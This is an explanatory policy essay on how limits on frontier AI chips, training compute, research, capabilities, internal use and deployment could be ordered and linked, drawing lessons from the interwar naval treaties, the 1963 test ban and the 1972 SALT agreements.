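# The order and linkage of limits on frontier AI training, capabilities and deployment

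## What can be limited, and how a limit moves effort

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a small number of companies train in very large data centres. Governments, researchers and some of those companies have proposed limits on chips, training computation, research into new methods, the abilities a model may reach, the developer's own use of the model, and its release to outsiders. The proposals differ in timing as much as in content. Some would start with one restriction and add others later, some would introduce several at once, and some would impose each restriction only after a stated event.

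Timing matters because all these activities draw on the same money, chips and people. A rule that makes one of them harder gives a developer a reason to put more into the others. Few of the proposed limits on AI exist yet, so estimates of how far this would happen are mostly predictions. The twentieth-century treaties on warships and nuclear weapons provide some historical evidence.

*Sequencing* means introducing limits in a planned order. *Linkage* means making one limit depend on another, so that the parties agree to them, keep them or lift them together. For example, a state might accept a cap on its own training runs only while a rival admits inspectors to its data centres. A *trigger* is a stated, measurable condition that brings a limit into force or lifts it, such as a score on a named test. One plan can use all three. A treaty could cap training immediately, add a limit on research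 when a model reaches a set test score, and let both limits lapse if either party withdraws.

### From chips to release

To build a new model, a developer first needs hardware, usually thousands of specialised chips working together. Governments can restrict those chips through export controls, caps on production or a register of where each one is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are unusually convenient to govern. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, processing power is easy to quantify, and very few firms can make the chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Data, algorithms and trained models are far harder to restrict because people can easily copy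 and share them.

An outsider checks a limit on chips by finding and counting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before this method fails. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Satellites can usually pick out a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant that look out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container.

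The evidence for the 10,000 line is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked to conceal it. Sales and ownership records provide some of the missing information. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total.

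Training begins with pretraining, a general stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Post-training then draws out and shapes what the model can do, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better attempts. Limits on training are usually set in *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A cap in FLOP restricts how much computation may go into one model, whereas a cap in FLOP/s, the number of operations hardware performs each second, restricts how fast a cluster may work. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each working at 40% of a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month and 10^26 FLOP in nine or ten months.

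The same arithmetic lets an inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, calculate the most training they could have done. Finding out what the chips actually did requires more information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training and *inference* (running a trained model to produce output). Power meters and network monitors added to existing hardware would help, but they cannot show the content of the computation. Chips with built-in verification might be able to, though expert opinion on them ranges from feasible in two years for some tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

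Koopmanschap and Barten list more intrusive methods that have been proposed: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning declared training work to see whether the results match. They expect these measures to be technically sufficient at sites an inspectorate already knows about, with a complete shutdown of the site as the last resort. Their analysis sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty, and does not model how the United States and China would check each other, so it does not show that the measures would be workable. A rule that counted only pretraining would also miss post-training, which a developer can do later and in smaller portions because it starts from an existing model.

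Research has no agreed unit of measurement. A government could restrict it by subject, by headcount or by the computation spent on experiments, but each is a poor proxy for whether somebody finds a better method. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed roughly the same data and computing power that researchers already had. Monitoring power use would not reveal a discovery of that sort. An outsider would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and records of who employs which researchers, which Koopmanschap and Barten include among the ways to find hidden data centres.

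A *capability limit* bars developers from building or using models beyond a measured level of ability. It becomes possible once training has produced a model that someone can test. Tests target the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into computer systems unaided, while training compute is only a proxy for them. But by the time a test shows that a finished model exceeds the limit, the model already exists and a thief can copy it. Testing at intervals during training helps, but outside testers still need access to the model, and a low score may mean only that the tester failed to bring the ability out.

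The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques inadequate for verifying a model's internal workings to another party. It sees more promise in confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on a secret model and a secret test, with each side learning only the result. This would probably not withstand every state-level attacker.

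Developers use a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. *Internal use* ranges from writing the company's software to helping with research on the next model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) is one of the few laws to treat it separately. The statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment and has its own duties. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

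The developer writes those summaries, and the state's records law gives the public no right to see them. Physical monitoring would add little, because a meter that showed heavy inference in a data centre would not show whether the work was for paying customers or for the company's own researchers.

A *deployment limit* is a rule on releasing a model or giving outsiders access to it. It can open access to the general public, restrict it to vetted customers or deny it to all outsiders, and it can set the terms of use. This is the easiest limit to check, because anyone can test whether a product is on sale by trying to buy it. But a buyer cannot tell whether the developer is already using a stronger model internally. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, a later deployment limit will have little effect because others will have copies.

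### Training compute in current law

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but they let developers above the threshold keep training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still has this wording. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the California Department of Technology's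 *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also use 10^26, and Illinois requires a yearly independent audit as well, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes. By contrast, four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would prohibit training above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

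California's path looks a little like sequencing, with information first and restrictions possibly later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma, since early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. In its account, the state collects evidence now so that it can write better rules later. The later steps are not settled. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches. As of mid-November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Californian law set no substantive standard that a frontier model had to meet before release.

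### Where the effort goes

*Displacement* is the movement of money, effort or rivalry from a limited category to one that is not limited. It can be geographical, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting data centres in another jurisdiction as one such workaround. Displacement can also be towards smaller systems, and Sastry and colleagues warn of narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. The form most relevant to the order of limits occurs within a single company, when it shifts its budget from one input to another.

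An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a developer's capability depends on its spending on training (T), research (R) and inference (I) according to the formula

capability = T^0.5 × R^0.3 × I^0.2

and that it has a budget of 100, which it splits 50, 30 and 20. Under this formula that is the best available split, since the exponents add up to one and each input's ideal share equals its exponent. A regulator now halves T.

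| Invented case | T | R | I | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100% |
| T halved, no reallocation | 25 | 30 | 20 | 71% |
| T halved, freed 25 goes to R and I | 25 | 45 | 30 | 87% |
| T halved, R frozen, freed 25 goes to I | 25 | 30 | 45 | 83% |

If the developer may not spend the freed 25 on anything else, capability is multiplied by 0.5^0.5 and falls to 71% of its old level. If it may spend the 25 elsewhere, its best option is to put 15 into research and 10 into inference, which raises both by half. That multiplies capability by a further 1.5^0.5, or about 1.22, so capability falls only to 87% of its old level and the limit loses more than half of its effect.

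Suppose the regulator responds by freezing research as well. All 25 then goes to inference, which rises from 20 to 45, and capability settles at 83%. The second limit lowers capability by less than four percentage points because spending can still move to inference. To hold capability at 71% with a single limit, the regulator would have to cut training spending to about 15 instead of 25.

The result depends above all on the formula's assumption that extra research or inference can smoothly make up for missing training. If the three inputs worked only in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe, halving T would halve capability, and the freed money would buy no improvement. If they were perfectly interchangeable, the limit would have no effect. AI presumably falls between these two cases, and how easily the inputs substitute for one another may differ between the first month of a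 limit and the fifth year. No evidence supports the exponents used in the formula.

The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the developer has no rivals, does not cheat, and spends every freed unit immediately, although good researchers are harder to find at short notice than chips. It covers only a single period, so it leaves out what builds up under a limit for later use, including any *overhang* (unused means of progress, such as stockpiled chips, that allow a jump when the limit ends).

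It also leaves out the delayed effect of research. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since a reference year. If methods became four times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP, and a cap written in plain FLOP would allow four times as much effective compute as before. Money that a training limit pushes into research can therefore weaken the limit a few years later.

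Lawmakers in the EU and California have provided for revising their thresholds, but for different purposes. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The California Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether the state's definition still picks out frontier models. One of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A threshold meant to track the frontier will tend to rise. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

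A cap meant to keep a particular danger out of reach has to come down over time, because each gain in efficiency means a smaller training run can produce that danger. Smaller runs fit in smaller buildings, which are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail, well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known facilities.

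## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: battleships first, cruisers later

Between the world wars, the largest navies limited their battleships first and their cruisers eight years later. In the meantime they competed in cruisers, and the case has become an example of how limits on one weapon can shift competition to another. *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference article, describes the treaty of 1922 as ending one arms race and inadvertently starting another. The record partly supports that description, but the navies had wanted more cruisers before they signed the treaty.

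### The bargain of 1922

Britain and Japan could not afford the battleship race that they and the United States had begun (Richard Fanning, *Peace and Disarmament*, 1994). Japanese naval spending nearly tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. The United States could have paid for a race, but its public would not have supported the expense. Delegates from the three countries, and from France and Italy, met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty the following February.

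The treaty text, printed in the Foreign Relations of the United States series as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty capped total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and no party could start building one for ten years, with a few listed exceptions. Aircraft carriers had separate national totals, in the same 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies.

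The rule for every other warship was much looser. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked.

The sequence was unplanned. The Americans wanted to limit all types of ship, but the talks on smaller vessels broke down over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed the limits on size and guns as a substitute. Fanning thinks an American guarantee of French security might have broken the deadlock, but Washington would not give one.

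The battleship limit depended on other concessions. Japan's naval strategists doubted that a fleet 60% the size of the American one could win a war in the Pacific. Japan accepted the ratio after the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their western Pacific islands, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Britain and Japan also gave up their alliance, which had worried the Americans. If one party gave notice of withdrawal, the treaty would end for all five.

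Compliance was simple to check, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors. It named every capital ship that each navy could keep, initially 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese, and required the parties to tell one another when they began and finished building a replacement.

### Why cruisers converged on one design

Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured ships, usually of 6,000 to 7,500 tons, that scouted for the battle fleet, protected convoys and attacked merchant shipping. Britain had by far the most at the start of the 1920s. During the First World War it had designed the larger Hawkins class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. Japan had built light cruisers during the war, and its 1920 building programme included twelve more cruisers. The United States commissioned none between 1908 and 1923, when the first of its 7,050-ton Omaha class was due.

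After the treaty, plans for cruisers grew quickly. Fanning reports that in 1923 Japan began four cruisers of 10,000 tons, the British naval staff recommended seventeen, and the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, asked for sixteen. Governments funded far fewer. Britain's Labour government cut a planned batch of eight to five. Congress authorised eight in 1924 but at first funded only two, and the navy did not start the first until October 1926. In 1927 the British Admiralty expected to complete nine new cruisers by 1929, against four for Japan and two for the United States. Dingman reports that in the five years or so after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage of all kinds as Japan and the United States combined.

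Nearly all the new cruisers were designed to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, partly because of the treaty's wording. A cruiser of 10,001 tons would have counted as a capital ship, which no navy could start building during the ten-year ban. Because the treaty did not cap total cruiser tonnage, a navy that built an 8,000-ton cruiser instead of a 10,000-ton one gained no extra tonnage for other ships. It saved some money, but its cruiser might then face a foreign one built to the limit.

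This led designers into awkward compromises. American studies found that a 6-inch gun would score more hits than an 8-inch gun because sailors could load its 100-pound shells by hand, while the 8-inch gun's 250-pound shells needed machinery. The General Board chose the 8-inch gun anyway, partly because it wanted more firepower than British cruisers had. British engineers struggled to make their own 8-inch guns work properly. By 1926, a senior Admiralty official thought that the newest ships had too much gun and too little protection.

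Demand for such ships existed before the limit, however. An American admiral had proposed building ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, and Hughes's proposal at Washington followed the General Board's advice. The American navy had also drawn up designs for cruisers of 8,250 and 12,000 tons. So the treaty ruled out the 12,000-ton design and made a size that one navy already favoured the standard for all navies.

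### Geneva, London and the end of the system

The three largest naval powers met at Geneva from June to August 1927 to extend the limits. France and Italy declined to take part. The United States proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with totals of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for itself and Britain. Britain would accept the ratio only for cruisers with 8-inch guns. It wanted seventy cruisers in all, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. Even at 6,000 tons each, seventy ships would come to 420,000 tons, more than the General Board's absolute maximum of 400,000.

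The countries also needed different ships. The United States had few Pacific bases, so it wanted large, long-range cruisers, whereas Britain had bases around the world and wanted many cruisers. A single tonnage total could not easily suit both. Soon after the conference failed, Time magazine reported that Britain would build only one of the three cruisers planned for the next year, while President Coolidge called for more American ones.

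Three years later the same countries reached agreement in London. The Depression had made savings more urgent, and all three governments sent senior politicians rather than leaving much of the negotiation to admirals. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also split the cruiser category, setting separate totals for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and ships with smaller guns. The United States could have more of the heavy cruisers and Britain more of the light ones.

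| Limit, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| All cruisers, 1922 | No total | No total | No total |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

The heavy-cruiser allowances average 10,000 tons per ship for the United States, about 9,800 for Britain and 9,000 for Japan, which shows how close the designs were to the old limit. The treaty also capped destroyers and submarines and extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and at Geneva Japan had proposed leaving smaller ones unlimited. The new treaty closed this gap by extending the definition to carriers of any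 size.

France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits, so the treaty gave the other three powers an escape clause. If one of the three judged that an outsider's new construction threatened its security, it could exceed its own limits after notifying the other two, who could then make proportionate increases. The clause resembled an imprecise trigger, since each government decided for itself whether the condition had been met.

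Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers and got just over 60%. To soften this, the United States agreed to finish its last three ships slowly, which left Japan with about 72% in 1935 and a falling share thereafter. The compromise still split the Japanese navy. The prime minister who had secured the treaty's approval was shot and later died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaties gradually pushed supporters out of influential naval posts.

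In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a further conference after Britain and the United States refused it full equality. Both treaties' limits on shipbuilding ended in December 1936. Britain, the United States and France tried to continue with a weaker agreement, which limited battleship guns to 14 inches. According to a copy of the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, that limit could rise to 16 inches if any of the original five parties had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused the 14-inch limit on 27 March, according to a list of court exhibits at Cultural Japan. In February 1938 it also refused to disclose its building plans.

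### How much of the cruiser race the treaty caused

The best evidence that the treaty limits shifted effort to other weapons comes from naval officers' recommendations. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, proposed 10,000-ton cruisers, longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation to make up for the Pacific bases that the treaty had ruled out. His proposal responded more to the ban on bases than to the battleship limit. France and Japan, which had smaller battleship allowances, also used cruisers and submarines to compensate, according to Pen & Sword's summary of its naval history *Warships After London*.

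However, cruiser building was already under way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes how light cruisers and battlecruisers strained national budgets before the Washington conference met. Britain wanted cruisers to protect its trade routes, whatever happened to battleships, and the United States had a fifteen-year gap in cruiser building to fill. In 1923 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, also presented new cruisers partly as work for shipyards with high unemployment.

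Navies would have built some of these ships without the treaty, perhaps at different sizes, but the surviving figures are not enough to determine how many. The treaty's effect on the ships' design is much clearer than its effect on how many were built.

Falling naval budgets are the strongest reason to doubt that the treaty merely moved the competition. In the invented example of a training limit, a developer could spend all the money it saved on research and inference. Navies could not redirect all their savings, because legislatures took much of the money back. A House subcommittee cut $100 million from the US Navy's budget for 1923. Japan's finance minister cut 50 million yen from the navy's estimates for 1925, though he spared the cruiser programme. Dingman finds that present-day historians generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending. Cruisers took a larger share of these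 smaller budgets, so the treaty seems to have moved some of the competition but not all of it.

The battleship limit also held, and its main provisions lasted until the end of 1936, almost fifteen years after the signing. The treaty allowed each party to convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Fanning calls the building holiday a sham because the British and Americans converted some of theirs. According to a U.S. Navy history, battleship allowances were already nearly full while carrier allowances were nearly empty, so the conversions moved hulls into a category that had its own ceiling.

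The naval treaties support starting with one category more than the cruiser race alone would suggest. Battleships were large, few and expensive, and *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes them as the period's ultimate symbols of military power. Limiting them brought early savings, and demanding a cruiser settlement at the same time could have lost the whole agreement. Leaving cruisers until later did allow governments to plan and fund fleets that later negotiators had to accommodate. But the delay is harder to blame for the failure at Geneva, because the countries had also failed to agree on cruisers in 1921, before the new programmes began.

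### Battleships and AI systems

Like the cruiser rule, a law that capped the FLOP used for each model, but not the number of models or the total computation, would give developers a reason to train every important model up to the limit. Splitting training into categories, as negotiators split cruisers in 1930, might help where developers have different needs, but no feature separates types of training as neatly as gun calibre separated cruisers.

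Other parts of the comparison are less encouraging. The cruiser race left the battleship limit intact because a navy could not combine several cruisers into a battleship, but research into training methods can erode a FLOP cap. The 35,000-ton limit also could not preserve the battleship's military importance. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that Japanese aircraft later struck the battleships the treaty had regulated.

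Disposing of a battleship was also easier to confirm than deleting a model would be. The treaty required a navy to disable a surplus battleship within six months, by removing its guns, ammunition and other equipment, and to finish scrapping it within eighteen. A developer that deleted a prohibited model would have to convince others that no copy of its weights remained, a problem that did not arise with ships.

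Finance ministries also supported the naval limits. That support weakened in the 1930s, when governments came to see spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. AI companies earn revenue from the models that a limit would restrict, so they would have a financial reason to oppose it from the start.

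## Nuclear test bans and SALT: the checkable limit first, and two limits tied together

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union postponed a ban on underground nuclear tests because they could not agree on how to check it, whereas the naval powers had postponed a limit on cruisers because they could not agree on numbers. In 1972, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two superpowers tied a limit on missile defences to a limit on missiles. Each agreement left open another way to compete. The signatories of the 1963 agreement tested underground, and after 1972 the superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

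### The test ban of 1963

Negotiators had been discussing a complete test ban for nearly a decade. The difficulty was that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but they might also spy while there. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

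Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific findings. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. American opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited its case.

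On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and signalled that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. ADST (2016), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, recounts that the Western powers had long favoured this as their fallback. But they worried that a weakly verified agreement would set a bad precedent. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

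Yearly counts from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI show the effect, as reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
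| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, and afterwards it tested only underground. The United States had begun to shift earlier. By 1962 it was already testing more often underground than in the atmosphere, and in no later year did it carry out more underground tests than it had that year. So the treaty explains the change in Soviet practice better than it explains the size of the American underground programme.

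The overall pace of testing barely changed. The three signatories together averaged about 58 tests a year from 1955 to 1963, which included a moratorium of nearly three years, and about 61 a year from 1964 to 1970. From 1964 until they stopped in the early 1990s, they carried out about 1,200 underground tests. France and China, which did not sign the treaty, carried out 69 atmospheric tests after 1963.

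### The later steps

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not limit the number of tests, and the two countries carried out 43 in 1974 and 50 in 1978.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. It prohibits all nuclear explosions and has its own international monitoring system, but it has not entered into force. As of October 2025, nine states that must ratify it for that to happen had not done so, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The association still credits the treaty with establishing a strong norm against testing, and since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested. But the norm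 was partly in place before the treaty, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992.

The partial ban arguably delayed the full one. It ended the signatories' atmospheric tests, whose fallout was the most obvious harm to the public, so voters had less reason to press for further limits. It also let weapons laboratories keep testing underground, which gave them an established programme to defend when a full ban came up again.

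This argument assumes that a full ban was available in 1963, but the evidence for that is weak. The parties disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well as the number of visits, so settling on five inspections might not have produced an agreement. The three countries had also observed a moratorium without a treaty from November 1958 to September 1961, and when it collapsed they carried out 246 tests in 1961 and 1962. The partial ban has been much more durable, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere since.

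The first step did little to bring about the second, however. Better verification came largely from a separate body, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 treaty used. Even with those methods, the comprehensive ban still lacks the ratifications it needs. If governments adopt the most checkable limit first, it may be the only limit they have for a long time.

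### Why limits on missiles depended on limits on defences

By the late 1960s each superpower deterred the other from a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. For the threat to work, enough of a superpower's warheads had to survive a first strike and reach their targets. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system reduces the number of warheads that reach their targets by firing interceptors at incoming missiles.

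Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each and expects 200 to survive a rival's surprise attack. All 200 warheads can reach their targets if the rival has no defences, but only 50 can if it is able to intercept 150. To get 200 through again, the country needs 350 surviving missiles, which means building up to 1,750 at the same survival rate. It therefore cannot safely accept a cap of 1,000 missiles unless the rival accepts a cap on interceptors.

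The dependence also ran the other way, because a country facing a growing number of missiles had a reason to defend its launch sites. The Nixon administration publicly justified its Safeguard defence system by citing the Soviet Union's large new SS-9 missiles, so a halt to the Soviet build-up would make a limit on Safeguard easier to accept.

Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing both offensive missiles and missile defences in December 1966, after the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The United States then began its own defence programme, which Nixon later redesigned as Safeguard. In August 1969, Safeguard survived in Congress by one vote.

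A cheaper way to counter defences was to fit each missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. In the invented example, the 200 surviving missiles would carry 600 warheads at three each, and 450 would get past the same defence. Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet defences, and flight tests began in August 1968.

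### The bargain of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, one to protect its capital and one for a group of land-based missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years and capped the number of launchers on submarines.

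| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other mainly with their own satellites. The *Interim Agreement* (1972, FAS copy) barred both from interfering with these satellites or deliberately concealing weapons from them. Silos and submarines were large enough to check by satellite, without inspectors.

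The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement were tied together in three ways. The Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon that the Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. The treaty also obliged both countries to keep negotiating further limits on offensive weapons. Finally, the American delegation stated that the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement within five years.

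The first link worked as planned, and both agreements took effect in October 1972. But the United States never acted on its five-year warning. The Interim Agreement's term ended in 1977 without a fuller treaty in force, yet the ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build a new defence system (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The treaty probably lasted so long partly because both sides doubted that the defences of the time were worth the money.

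Nixon also tried a broader form of linkage, in which progress in the talks would depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Soviet diplomats rejected the connection, and Moscow had limited influence over North Vietnam. The two governments signed the 1972 agreements while the war was escalating. A settlement in Vietnam would not have made a missile cap safer to accept in the way that a limit on interceptors did, because interceptors directly changed the military value of missiles.

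### How the warheads multiplied

Capping missile defences should have weakened the case for MIRVs, since they would have fewer interceptors to overwhelm. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed that the two countries "stop where we are", with no new launchers, defences or MIRVs. He warned the National Security Council that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him present the plan to the Soviet delegation, so nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted it.

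A MIRV ban would soon become much harder to verify. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but they could not count the warheads inside a finished missile. Once a country had tested enough to deploy MIRVs, only inspectors at its missile sites could check a limit, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven MIRV flight tests of its Minuteman missile and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

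In April 1970, each government made a proposal that the other was unlikely to accept. Both plans banned deployment. The American plan also banned testing and required on-site inspections, but allowed production. The Soviet plan banned production but allowed testing, and had no inspections. Each plan suited the country that offered it, since the Americans had already tested their system and the Soviets had not. According to Kieninger, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, included the inspections because he expected Moscow to reject them.

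Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, also doubts that verification was the main obstacle to banning MIRVs. He notes that a government advisory committee thought a flight-test ban could work without on-site inspections (*Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He argues that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons. Washington also saw MIRVs as a cheap way to offset the 200 to 300 missiles that Soviet factories were producing each year, and the ABM Treaty did not remove that motive.

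In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 Soviet warheads. That was about three and a half warheads per American missile. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, and Kieninger reports that it then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Krepon writes that MIRVs pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads.

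Extra warheads also made a first strike more attractive. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile. A missile with eight accurate warheads can threaten four silos, each of which may hold a missile with several warheads. The US arms control agency calculated in 1969 that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against American silos, far more than Safeguard's few hundred interceptors could stop.

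The United States had already been developing MIRVs for seven years when the 1972 agreements were signed. With launchers frozen, adding warheads to each missile became one of the main ways left to expand. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had the advantage. In November 1974 the two countries agreed on a framework that limited each to 1,320 MIRVed missiles, according to the nuclear security non-profit NTI. At three warheads per missile, that limit would have allowed each country nearly 4,000 warheads. Briefing reporters afterwards, Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about MIRVs in 1969 and 1970.

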